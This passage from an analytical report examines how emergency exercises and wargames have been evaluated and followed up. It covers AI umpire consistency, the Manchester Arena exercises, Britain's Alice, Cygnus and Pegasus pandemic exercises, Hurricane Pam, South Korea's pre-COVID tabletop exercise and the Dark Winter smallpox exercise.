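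Running more games cannot settle this disagreement. If a model starts a war in half of 20 games, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, and 1,000 games would cut it to about three. But if the model is much more warlike than real leaders, the larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model starts wars.

### Language models as umpires

Umpiring takes up much of the time in a human game, and AI has cut it from hours to minutes in US Air Force trials, according to Small Wars Journal. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested how consistent AI umpires are. He had different umpires rule again on 378 player actions from nine games, keeping the same roll of a 20-sided die for each action.

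In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook required a 9 and added a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to use its own judgement, required a 12 and gave no bonus, so the same action failed.

Asking a model to rule a second time changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when it started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it, and 14% to 16% when it set the number itself. Such changes are hard to notice from the totals. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the number of successes rose by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled out.

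The players in this test followed a fixed script, so a changed ruling could not affect their later moves, as it could in a real game. If each ruling had a 15% chance of changing, independently of the others, a conclusion that depended on five rulings would survive a second run only about 44% of the time (0.85^5). Epstein, who is affiliated with the project that produced the exercise, measured consistency, not accuracy. He also did not test human umpires, who may be just as inconsistent.

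In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that models will ever replace people in games about human decisions, because human players forget things, hold grudges and care about survival. Her objection is strongest when a game is meant to predict what officials will do, but weaker when those officials would consult AI systems in a real crisis, which is why League and Dawson want models in the games.

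According to Defense One (2025), AI is safest to use in games on familiar topics, where people can check its results by other means, and riskiest in a new game about a poorly understood problem. Most exercises on loss of control are of the second kind.

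## Whether taking part improves a later response

Language models can stand in for players when a game is meant to forecast decisions, but officials who don't take part get no practice. Practice may help even when the scenario turns out wrong, because people who know their roles and their colleagues can adapt. The best evidence comes from Manchester, where health workers held two exercises about two months before a suicide bombing.

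### Manchester in 2017

Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop exercise on 22 March 2017, brought together 108 health workers, mainly commanders. In the scenario, two simultaneous incidents injured about 400 people, including children and people with burns. The players used a new draft plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital in the region would take.

A week later, Exercise Socrates tested the plan in real time. The scenario was a bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. Ambulance staff allocated simulated patients to hospitals, and hospital staff decided who needed treatment first and planned their care.

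On 22 May a bomber killed 22 people as a concert ended at the Manchester Arena. Police later counted 237 survivors with physical injuries, 111 of whom needed hospital care, according to the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022). The ambulance service used the draft plan that night.

Skryabina and colleagues then surveyed health workers who had responded to this attack or to two others in London that year. They received 86 replies, 79 of them about Manchester. Of those who replied, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The table shows some of their answers, with ratings averaged.

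| Question | Took part in an exercise | Did not take part |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of own training | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Rating of own response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Rating of employer's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Rating of employer's internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Clear about own main role | 92% | 90% |
| Followed the major incident plan | 79% | 79% |
| Had practised the plan in the past three years | 89% | 46% |
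| Understood how weaknesses in the plan would be addressed | 89% | 62% |

The researchers compared the two groups on 18 measures of how well the response and the preparation for it had worked. Only the rating of people's own training differed clearly (p = 0.001). If the exercises had made no difference and the measures were independent, at least one result this strong would occur about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably real. But people who had taken part in an exercise did not rate their own response, or their employer's, clearly higher than the others did.

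One possible reason is that staff who had done the exercises guided those who had not. An interviewee reported colleagues saying they were glad that people who had done the exercises were there, "because you knew what you were doing". If so, both groups would have performed better and the survey would understate the exercises' effect. The survey results would look much the same, however, if the exercises had made little difference to anyone.

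The researchers also interviewed 21 Manchester responders, and the interviews are more informative than the ratings. One interviewee said that managers would not have used the draft plan that night without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. The plan already set how many patients each hospital would take, so ambulance controllers did not have to phone each one to ask. Another interviewee kept operating theatre space free for head injuries because they had learned to do so in the exercise. Staff had also fixed problems with the blood supply in the weeks between the exercises and the attack.

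Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. "Objective" is hard to defend, because the main outcomes are what volunteers remembered months later, and nobody compared treatment times or survival with and without the exercises. Three of the five researchers worked in Public Health England's emergency response department when the exercises took place, although none of them helped to deliver the exercises. Still, the account of how managers came to use the plan is more convincing than a general feeling of being prepared, because it includes a specific decision and the reason for it.

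### The tabletop or the real-time exercise?

Of the 28 respondents who attended Socrates, 24 (86%) said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who attended Elsa, the tabletop exercise.

Eight people attended both exercises, so these groups overlap. Of the people who attended only one, 19 of the 20 at Socrates credited it, compared with two of the five at Elsa. A gap that large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. Among the eight who attended both, five credited Socrates and three credited Elsa, a difference of only two people.

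The respondents' jobs may explain part of the gap. Elsa was mainly for commanders, while 70% of the survey's respondents had worked in operational roles on the night. A nurse might get more from practising patient care than from discussing a regional plan. Skryabina and colleagues say they had too few participants to analyse the two exercises separately, so their study is only weak evidence that a tabletop exercise on its own improves a response.

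### What went wrong outside the hospitals

The public inquiry supports the claim about the hospital plan. Its chairman, Sir John Saunders, accepted that the plan "worked well", because casualties went to the hospitals best equipped to treat their injuries and staff were waiting for them. But he was concerned about how long it took patients to get there.

Only three paramedics went into the room where the bomb had exploded, and for the first 44 minutes there was just one. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising hoardings, crowd barriers and tables. Firefighters had suitable stretchers but did not join the rescue. The emergency services' commanders did not gather in one place or communicate effectively. Saunders concluded that one of the victims, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the response had been better.

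The emergency services had also rehearsed in May 2016, when Exercise Winchester Accord staged an attack at the Trafford Centre, a shopping centre in Greater Manchester. Sky News' *Manchester Arena inquiry* reports that firefighters and paramedics did not arrive for more than two hours in the exercise because the police failed to call them forward. The police force duty officer, who runs the first stage of the response, had too much to do, as happened again in the bombing a year later. Saunders called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity", according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'*.

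In July 2016, Exercise Sherman simulated an attack in the same room at Manchester Arena that a bomber attacked ten months later, The Independent reported. Despite this close match, problems that earlier exercises had exposed recurred during the response to the bombing. The chief constable of Greater Manchester Police later admitted that the force "did not act upon learning from previous exercises" that could have reduced the burden on the duty officer.

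Exercises can even give people practice in doing the wrong thing. A fire officer told the inquiry that in joint exercises in 2014, police officers lost interest once they had dealt with the attackers and did not help the other services with casualties. The National reports that he and an ambulance colleague had "strong words" with the police after the first of these exercises, but the same thing happened at another later that year.

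### How long the benefit lasts

Timing may explain the contrast between the hospitals and the emergency services, since the hospitals had rehearsed two months before the attack and the police a year before. Several interviewees thought this mattered. One said the response was "fresh in everybody's head". Another panicked for a couple of minutes, found the card listing the tasks for the role, and then "just fell into training mode", but was unsure whether this would have happened six months after the exercise.

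The study can't show how quickly the benefit fades, because the time between exercise and attack was about the same for everyone who attended Elsa or Socrates. The hospitals also differed from the police in other ways. Their staff fixed problems soon after the exercises, and their plan worked with little communication on the night, while the emergency services had to share information about a dangerous scene as events unfolded.

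If recency does matter, few organisations will be as lucky as the Manchester hospitals. English hospitals hold a live exercise every three years, so if an attack is equally likely at any time, the chance that it comes within two months after one is 2/36, or about 6%. For their yearly tabletop exercise, the chance is 2/12, or about 17%. South Korean health officials were also lucky to have held an exercise in December 2019, just before COVID-19 reached them.

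### Evidence that stops at satisfaction and knowledge

The Manchester survey provides clear evidence for the first level of the Kirkpatrick model, participants' reaction. Its evidence of learning is mixed. Staff who had taken part in an exercise better understood how their employers would improve the plan, but were no clearer about their roles. The evidence of changed behaviour is interviewees' accounts of what they did differently. The evidence of results is the inquiry's finding that the hospital plan worked and an interviewee's claim that Socrates led managers to use it.

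Few studies measure whether taking part in an exercise changes later behaviour. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) selected 29 studies from more than 16,000 search results. Most often, these studies evaluated exercises with questionnaires, and some also used debriefs or a test afterwards. These methods can show that participants were satisfied or had learned something. Some studies used observers, but watching people during an exercise does not show what they will do in a real emergency. The reviewers write that there is "no doubt" that exercises are an excellent tool for improving disaster response, but their evidence better supports their call for more rigorous evaluation.

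*Improving Mass Casualty Event Response* (Katz-Dana, Shiri and colleagues, 2025) goes further than a questionnaire by comparing a hospital's performance in drills before and after training. In October 2023, during the war, thousands of displaced people arrived in the Israeli city of Eilat, whose only hospital had 65 beds. The health ministry ran a mass-casualty drill there and found many gaps. For example, the holding area for patients awaiting surgery or transfer never opened, and staff had no forms for ordering blood. Trainers then ran workshops and real-time simulations for 80 doctors and nurses. The ministry held a second drill a week after the training ended, and this time the holding area and the blood-ordering system both worked.

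This is evidence about behaviour, and outside evaluators collected it. But the study had no comparison hospital, and staff were likely to improve somewhat anyway because they had already been through one ministry drill. Nobody has tested how much they remembered months later.

Defence planners have similar doubts about wargames. Wong and Heath, both experienced wargamers, write in *Is the Department of Defense Making Enough Progress in Wargaming?* (2021) that "little to no empirical research" shows that wargaming promotes learning, creative thinking or problem solving. They also warn of "negative learning", in which players form false beliefs, for instance that logistics will take care of itself.

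*Wargaming Preferences* (2024) is more favourable, citing extensive research in which educational games increased players' knowledge and improved skills such as negotiation. A comparison of classes at the US Naval War College also found that a wargame about the battle of Leyte Gulf increased learning, although instructors chose whether their classes would play. These findings weaken Wong and Heath's claim about individual learning, but they don't show whether a military organisation learns from its games. What players learn from a game about a past battle can also be checked against the accepted history, which isn't possible for a game about a future war.

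### Problems that appear only in real time

In April 2018, Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg received 103 simulated casualties over four hours. In the scenario, a truck bomb had exploded at a nearby military base. Soldiers in make-up played most of the casualties, and each casualty carried a hidden card listing their injuries. Staff treated them in real time while observers checked that no procedure took less time than it would in reality. Once a casualty reached an operating theatre or a ward, a card on a whiteboard replaced the actor.

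In the exercise described in *Determining surgical surge capacity with a hybrid simulation exercise* (Blimark, Robinson and colleagues, 2023), the hospital coped with the number of patients, and at least one operating theatre was always free. But observers noticed several problems that earlier tabletop exercises had missed. When trolleys ran out, staff dragged casualties along the floor or moved them on office chairs. Chest drains also ran short, and staff had long discussions with the hospital's command group about getting more. As doctors moved to the most urgent patients, the area for the next most urgent sometimes had no doctor.

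The X-ray department shows why such problems are hard to find by discussion. Only one surgeon was there at first to decide where each patient should go next, so patients had to wait, and nobody had planned who would look after them. Some teams left patients on ventilators there without monitoring, and the observers declared those patients dead. A manager at a table could have missed this problem because the hospital had more than four times the scanning capacity it needed. Sixty casualties had full trauma scans of about seven minutes each, or 420 minutes in total, and the hospital's eight scanners provided 1,920 minutes over the four hours.

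Finding other problems did not require 103 casualties. Nobody had told the staff who sterilise surgical instruments about the emergency, and the hospital had two command groups with no clear division of responsibility. A facilitator could have found both problems by asking who receives the alert and who decides on supplies. Blimark and colleagues did not run a tabletop exercise on the same scenario, so they can't show how many of the problems a good discussion would have caught.

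### What discussion can train

A tabletop exercise is a good way to teach people a plan and their part in it. Elsa introduced the new casualty plan to more than a hundred people in a day. Skryabina and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which participants most valued talking to people from other organisations. These contacts can help later. One Manchester responder recalled arriving at the hospital that night and recognising people from Socrates: "we looked at each other and went, okay, we've done this".

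Discussion is much worse at showing whether people can do everything they have promised. In a tabletop exercise, a duty officer can say that he would alert the fire service, direct armed officers and brief the ambulance commander, and each answer takes a few seconds. On the night of the Manchester attack, the duty officer had to do such tasks at the same time, and other people had difficulty reaching him by phone. Staff need to carry out real tasks under time pressure to discover an overload like this, and to practise skills such as moving patients or getting blood to an operating theatre.

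Real-time exercises cost more, and the one in Gothenburg took seven months to plan. Its organisers saved some effort by using cards and whiteboards for the later stages of treatment. Conversely, organisers of a tabletop exercise could keep most of it as discussion but have participants carry out the few tasks most likely to fail, such as reaching the duty officer while everyone else is also calling.

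## What happened to the findings: recommendations and follow-up

Skills practised in an exercise fade and staff change jobs, but a finding that leads to a new plan, law or stockpile can help people who never took part. HHS finished its report on Crimson Contagion too late to act on it before COVID-19. British officials had much more time, because they had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak almost four years before the pandemic and an influenza pandemic more than three years before it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which could compel officials to hand over documents and testify under oath, later traced what they did with the results.

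### Exercise Alice

In February 2016, health officials met in London for Exercise Alice. The scenario was an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus that has killed about a third of the people known to have caught it. According to the Inquiry chair's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the fictional outbreak began with three hospital patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts.

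The players asked how South Korea had handled a real MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They debated whether people who had been near a patient should be asked or legally required to isolate, and whether hotels could house them. They finished with 12 actions, including a diagnostic test with a plan to scale up its use, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

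The health department had commissioned the exercise, so it was responsible for assigning each action to someone, but it never did. Sir Christopher Wormald, the department's top civil servant, told the Inquiry that officials had partly carried out some of the actions. They did not write the paper on South Korea or plan for quarantine. In September 2020 the department conceded that understanding more fully how Asian countries had responded might have helped it start building testing systems earlier.

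Alice came closer to the real pandemic than the more famous Event 201 did, because the players discussed measures that Britain had to improvise in 2020. But 50 cases is a small outbreak, and a plan for 650 contacts would not have covered a whole country. The test plan would have been useful because it would have made officials ask which laboratories could do the work. In January 2017 Public Health England, the agency then responsible for outbreaks, said it had done everything it could about limited laboratory capacity. Its chief executive later told the Inquiry that the agency had never planned for mass testing.

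Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary at the time of Alice, went further in his evidence, saying that Britain might have avoided its first lockdown if it had learned from abroad (BBC News, *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*). Nobody can test that claim, but Hunt had little to gain from making it, since he was in charge when the department let the actions lapse.

The department and the health service had acted quickly on an exercise the year before. In March 2015, staff at four English hospital centres found that they could treat one Ebola patient but would struggle with several. Shortly afterwards, officials set up a programme for highly dangerous infections, and the health service commissioned four airborne-disease centres with two beds each. Eight beds would not prepare the country for a pandemic, but the gap was narrow, and officials could order, pay for and count the beds needed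 to address it.

### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus was far larger than Alice. Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health services, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons responded to a simulated influenza pandemic. In the scenario, up to half the population would fall ill, and between 200,000 and 400,000 more people than usual would die. The exercise centred on four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre.

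The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, care homes and mortuaries could not expand enough, departments had planned separately, and many people relied on memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans.

The UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) lists 22 detailed lessons, some of them too vague to check. Under lesson 9, "all organisations" should examine staff absence, so nobody in particular is responsible. Lesson 7 names the health department, but the department only has to "further develop" its strategy for antiviral drugs, with no deadline and no way to tell when the work is finished.

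Ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 at a subcommittee of the National Security Council, where Prime Minister Theresa May called it the greatest risk facing the country. They agreed to consider asking people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at more radical ways of slowing transmission. According to Hallett, nobody mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus.

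In March 2017 the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the work. The board's April 2017 plan covered social care, staff absence, the management of deaths and a draft emergency law. It left out all three ideas that ministers had agreed to pursue, which were the ones most likely to have led officials to consider a lockdown.

The work soon fell behind. In August 2017 a senior official warned that the health department had not committed enough resources. The board missed its early 2018 deadline, and ministers gave it roughly another year. The board then did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. The ministerial subcommittee did not meet after February 2017.

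By June 2020, officials had completed eight of the 22 lessons. The unfinished work included plans to expand health and social care and a revision of the 2011 influenza strategy. Scotland had finished 14 of the 22 when the pandemic began, although its board had also stopped meeting for several months. The Welsh board did not finish its work either, apparently because officials were waiting for the UK government to update the strategy.

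Cygnus did change one part of the real response. The draft Pandemic Influenza Bill, which was in the board's work plan, became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act that Parliament passed in March 2020. According to the UK government (2026), the draft lacked some of the powers officials turned out to need. Having a draft to work from is still the best-documented benefit of the exercise.

### How a committee can reassure a minister

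Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, and officials told him about Cygnus and the readiness board. He told the Inquiry, "I'd been reassured that essentially everything was in hand", because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen".

The board existed, but it stopped meeting four months after Hancock arrived, and an official had already warned that it lacked resources. Hancock's account conveniently shifts some of the blame to his advisers, but the missed meetings and unfinished tasks are documented independently of his recollection.

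Japanese officials had gained confidence from nuclear drills that went smoothly. Cygnus went badly, but a minister still drew comfort from it because the problems had been written down and a committee formed. The wording of the UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* may have contributed. Its summary of findings first calls the emergency structures "a sound basis" for responding to pandemic influenza, and only then explains that the plans and capabilities were not good enough. Hallett concludes that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves".

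Hancock would have learned more by asking how many of the 22 lessons were complete and when the board had last met, because asking whether a process existed could not have revealed the problem.

### What the exercises never covered

Hallett lists six limitations of the British exercises. No exercise tested a new infectious disease on the scale of an epidemic, so officials never practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Cygnus skipped early containment. Officials also rarely asked "what if" questions. They had rehearsed a deadly coronavirus that infected few people and an influenza virus that infected millions, but nobody combined the two scenarios to ask what to do about a new virus that was both dangerous and widespread.

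Local organisations played too small a part. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together councils, emergency services and other local bodies, took part in Cygnus. The results were also hard to get. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, received the Cygnus report in 2020 only because another organisation had gone to court. It first heard of Alice in autumn 2022, through the Inquiry. Two experts on health inequality read the material from 12 exercises and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

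These gaps limit what better follow-up could have achieved. A government that acted on every lesson from Cygnus would have had more capacity in hospitals and care homes but still no plan for testing millions of people. Hallett believes Britain would have been "far better prepared" if officials had learned properly from past exercises. That is plausible if those exercises include Alice, but much less certain for Cygnus alone.

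Officials also had earlier warnings about infection control. In June 2003, after SARS reached Britain, players in Exercise Shipshape drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. Several of these came up in other exercises before 2020, when all of them were problems again.

### Why officials did not act

Witnesses most often blamed a shortage of staff and money. Hallett adds three causes. Officials produced long documents instead of building laboratories or buying equipment, and used jargon that disguised unfinished tasks. People changed jobs often and took their knowledge with them. Because few outsiders saw the reports, few could complain that nothing had happened.

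The dispute about staffing centres on Operation Yellowhammer, the government's emergency planning in case Britain left the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 the Cabinet Office team responsible for civil emergencies paused all but a few essential tasks to work on it. Northern Ireland also moved staff off pandemic work, and the Scottish board cancelled or postponed meetings, partly for the same reason.

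Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had nevertheless made Britain "match fit" for COVID-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could move to the pandemic response. Michael Gove, another minister involved, agreed. The Inquiry also heard that officials had learned more about supply chains, built closer relationships with industry and increased stocks of critical medicines.

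Both men had reason to defend the decision, but their claim is credible because extra staff and medicines are useful in almost any emergency. It does not show that the trade was good. Spare staff could help run a testing system, but somebody still had to design it, and in 2020 Britain had to build one from scratch.

Brexit also does little to explain how the delays began. The actions from Alice had no owners in 2016, and the readiness board had missed its first deadline by the spring of 2018. Hallett concludes that the board would have finished late even without Yellowhammer. A Cabinet Office official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced the office to change its priorities, or about two a year. Planners should therefore expect interruptions to an exercise's follow-up and decide beforehand which tasks must continue.

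### Hurricane Pam and South Korea

In July 2004, only 13 months before New Orleans flooded, about 300 federal, state and local officials spent several days in Louisiana responding to the fictional Hurricane Pam, which sent water over the city's levees. The planners estimated that more than 60,000 people could die. The participants listed weaknesses and also drafted parts of a response plan.

FEMA then postponed follow-up workshops for lack of money, and the plan was still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. Katrina flooded most of the city and killed more than 1,000 people, far fewer than the planners had feared, partly because many more residents left in time. The unfinished draft was of some use. It called for rescuers to take people by boat or helicopter to dry collection points, where buses would pick them up. Rescuers took people to such points after Katrina,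 but officials were still arranging the buses, and many survivors waited for days without enough food or water.

South Korea held a tabletop exercise about five weeks before its first COVID-19 case. On 17 December 2019, some two dozen government disease experts considered a scenario in which a family brought an unknown pneumonia home from China. They worked out how to identify the cause and test for it. The country's first COVID-19 case followed on 20 January 2020, and regulators approved a commercial test on 4 February, more than three weeks before American laboratories received permission to use their own tests.

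Lee Sang-won, one of the experts, told Reuters that the exercise had saved a lot of time in developing a test, and he attributed the choice of scenario to luck. His account is credible because the players then did the work themselves, so they needed no report, committee or handover. But he was judging his own team's exercise, and nobody has measured how much time it saved.

South Korea also had much more capacity to respond. Hallett describes how, after its 2015 MERS outbreak, the country built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing rapidly. The exercise may have saved days or weeks, but without those laboratories a good test would have reached far fewer people.

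| Exercise | Time before the real event | What had changed by then | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, February 2016 | 47 months | Some actions partly carried out | Paper on South Korea, plan for quarantine |
| Cygnus, October 2016 | 39 months | Draft emergency law, some work on managing deaths | Plans to expand health and social care, new strategy |
| Hurricane Pam, July 2004 | 13 months | Draft plans, including one for rescue | A finished plan, buses |
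| South Korea, December 2019 | 5 weeks | A method for identifying and testing for an unknown virus | Not reported |

The table has too few cases to show what makes follow-up succeed, but more time clearly did not guarantee it. The useful results were specific products that a small team could finish by itself, such as a draft law or a testing method. The work that stalled usually needed money or the agreement of several organisations. After an exercise, the easier findings may therefore progress quickly while the most important ones remain untouched.

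### The Inquiry's remedy

Hallett recommends that the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise. Within six months they should publish an action plan listing each action and the body responsible for it. Both documents should go into one online archive for everyone involved in emergency planning, with exceptions for national security. The four governments should also hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering the period from the first cases through several waves over a number of years.

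The rule about naming a responsible body would have directly addressed the failure after Alice. The deadlines would have made less difference after Cygnus, because the readiness board had a work plan by April 2017, six months after the exercise. That plan failed later, when the board stopped meeting. Hallett's recommendation on exercises doesn't explicitly require a completion date for each action. Under a separate recommendation, governments would report to their parliaments on timescales and progress, but only every three years, and the readiness board went a whole year without meeting while the public was unaware.

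Publishing reports could help fill that gap by letting outsiders follow up on unfinished work. Mark Lloyd, who led the Local Government Association, said that knowing about issues such as quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". Councils could not act on a report they had never seen, though his claim is easy to make in hindsight. But officials may soften a report's findings if they know the public will read it.

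### Exercise Pegasus

The first big test of these recommendations was Exercise Pegasus, which the government describes as the largest pandemic simulation in British history. Every government department and the devolved governments took part in three main days of play, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. A minister said in a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026) that about 6,000 professionals took part in each phase.

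The design corrected several earlier faults. The virus was new, the first two phases covered its emergence and containment, and the organisers deliberately chose a scenario unlike previous pandemics, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026). Local forums across the country took part. In Shetland, local responders dealt with injects that tested how a pandemic would affect a remote community, according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). The organisers also used 16 focus groups and four surveys to hear from the public, charities and businesses.

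Pegasus was still gentler than a real pandemic. Baroness Finn, an opposition peer, pointed out that the players had weeks to rest between phases, whereas a real one is relentless and exhausting. The minister replied that the exercise was partly meant to make sure that people and processes were in place and that people knew each other. That is a reasonable aim, but an exercise played on separate days cannot show whether a team could keep going for months.

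The UK government has been much slower to publish than Hallett recommended. Live play ended on 5 November 2025, so a report within three months would have appeared by early February 2026. Instead, Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025) reproduces a health minister's answer that a single report would cover all the phases, including a recovery phase planned for 2026. The UK government later promised the full report by winter 2026, and the Welsh Government said that the two governments would each publish a report at the end of the year. In early December 2026, 13 months after live play ended, the UK government had still not published the final report.

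The government could have published the findings about containment separately, since a later session on recovery does not make them less urgent. It can still argue that an exercise is not over until its last phase, which it planned for the summer. Counted from the end of August, a report in December would be only a few weeks late.

The government did better on the action plan. Its new pandemic strategy, published on 25 March 2026, less than five months after live play ended, includes early findings from Pegasus and a list of actions for England. Most have a lead department and fall within one of three periods up to 2030. For example, the health department must complete a draft law covering every type of pandemic by March 2027. These actions are much more precise than the lessons from Cygnus. Without the full report, however, nobody outside government can check whether the list leaves out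 an awkward finding, as the readiness board's plan did in 2017.

Several of the early findings are familiar. Local organisations needed clearer guidance on who makes decisions, care homes and other social care providers needed clearer advice on controlling infection, and employers could not do enough fit-testing (checking that each person's protective mask seals properly). Scotland had not finished acting on the Cygnus lessons about fit-testing and social care capacity when COVID-19 arrived. The new strategy commits money to assessing how much fit-testing employers can do, but promises only to "explore options" for raising the rates. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* quotes Joanna Killian, Lloyd's successor at the Local Government Association, as telling the Inquiry that "in many ways we are where we were pre-2020", referring mainly to social care.

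How much of the plan survives may again depend on funding. Lord Scriven, a vice-president of the same association, told the House of Lords that local forums understood their roles better after Pegasus but could not afford to keep the staff they had trained. The minister pointed to £460 million for health and a trial scheme for local forums, and deferred other funding questions.

*UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public Cabinet Office dashboard that tracks how the government is carrying out the Inquiry's recommendations. A similar dashboard for the findings of each exercise would make it harder for a board to stop work unnoticed. The government has also promised to run a major national exercise every year and publish the findings. If each report takes as long as the one on Pegasus, officials will begin each exercise before they have published the findings of the previous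 one.

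## Exercises as persuasion

British officials did not finish acting on most of the lessons from Cygnus. The American smallpox exercise Dark Winter had reached the top of government much faster. Within about three months, Vice-President Dick Cheney had watched recordings of it and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school. Dark Winter's designers probably exaggerated how easily smallpox spreads, which suggests that an exercise can influence leaders even if its scenario is inaccurate.

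### Dark Winter

Four organisations outside government, including a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University, held the Dark Winter exercise at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington on 22 and 23 June 2001. Most of the players were former senior officials. Sam Nunn, who had spent 24 years on the Senate Armed Services Committee, played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself.

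*Dark Winter* (2001), the script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, covers three National Security Council meetings set in December 2002. At the first, the players learned that Oklahoma City had 20 confirmed cases of smallpox and that doctors suspected 30 more in three states. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine for about 280 million people. The players had to decide whether to vaccinate only key workers and people who had been near a patient, or everyone in the affected cities.

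Six days later in the scenario, there were 2,000 cases in 15 states and 1.25 million doses of vaccine left. Crowds were mobbing vaccination clinics, and the governor of Texas stopped travel from Oklahoma. By the third meeting there were 16,000 cases and no vaccine. Briefers projected 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by early February.

The script includes the case counts for all three meetings, which suggests the players' choices could change little. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) describes the players as watching "helplessly" while the disease spread.

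### Why it made an impression

*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) states that the organisers wanted to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face in a bioterrorist attack. Pitt Med reports that they also meant to shock influential people in Washington. "It succeeded magnificently," Tara O'Toole, one of the main designers, told the magazine. The sociologist Andrew Lakoff, in *Unprepared*, likewise presents the exercise as a teaching tool that biodefence advocates built to convince officials of the threat.

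The organizers staged Dark Winter like a play. The players sat at a long table under theatre lights while several dozen observers watched from the dark. Mock news reports interrupted the meetings, and the briefers showed photographs of smallpox patients. The players had to ration the vaccine, and Nunn then had to explain the government's decisions at a press conference. Journalists were among the observers, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* page.

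*Smallpox* (O'Toole, 1999) had already presented a written scenario of a smallpox attack on a fictional American city "to provoke thought and dialogue". The staged version added famous players, who could repeat its message to former colleagues, and gave them an experience they would remember. But players who have had to ration vaccine for a frightened country will remember it equally well whether the scenario assumes that each patient infects three people or ten.

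### How fast smallpox spreads

The briefers told the players that a single smallpox patient had historically infected 13 to 20 others. For their projection, the designers assumed that the attack itself infected 3,000 people and that each patient then infected ten others, with generations of cases 17 days apart. A note for the briefer described the numbers as "highly speculative".

J. Michael Lane, a former head of smallpox eradication at the CDC, thought the rate was far too high. In Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, he said that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. They became contagious only when they had symptoms, and by then most felt too ill to leave bed. He also called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also concluded that a patient rarely infected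 five or more others.

Some evidence supported the designers. The British researchers Gani and Leach estimated that each patient in a modern smallpox outbreak would infect four to six others in the community, but perhaps 10 to 12 before the authorities recognised the disease, according to CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001). In 1970 one traveller started an outbreak in a German hospital that made 19 other people ill, including a man who had only walked into the lobby by mistake.

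Barrett points out in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* that the designers took their assumptions largely from Yugoslavia's 1972 outbreak. He adds that they ignored its social conditions, especially the fact that it mainly struck marginalised Kosovan Albanians. The outbreak ended after 175 cases, though only once the authorities had vaccinated most of the population.

*Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) explains that a modeller has to choose the rate of spread in advance. The table starts with the 3,000 people infected in the attack and shows how much that choice matters.

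| New infections per patient | Where the rate comes from | Cases in the fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Top of Lane's usual range | 81,000 |
| 5 | More than most patients infected, according to the National Academies | 375,000 |
| 6 | Top of Gani and Leach's range for spread in the community | 648,000 |
| 10 | Dark Winter | 3 million |

A rate of ten is defensible for the first weeks of an outbreak that nobody has noticed. The designers kept it for three more generations, after officials had identified the disease, closed schools and restricted travel. The players saw only this worst-case projection.

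### What changed in Washington

Nunn testified to Congress a month after Dark Winter that a biological attack "fits no existing category of security threats". Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, referred to the exercise several times. These statements show that the exercise got leaders' attention, but not that it changed what they did.

The organisers' side makes a bigger claim, that a briefing led the government to order vaccine. According to Pitt Med, O'Toole and others briefed Cheney in September 2001, and the government ordered new vaccine within the week. The magazine cites no document linking the two events, and the university that publishes it had recently hired O'Toole and her entire staff.

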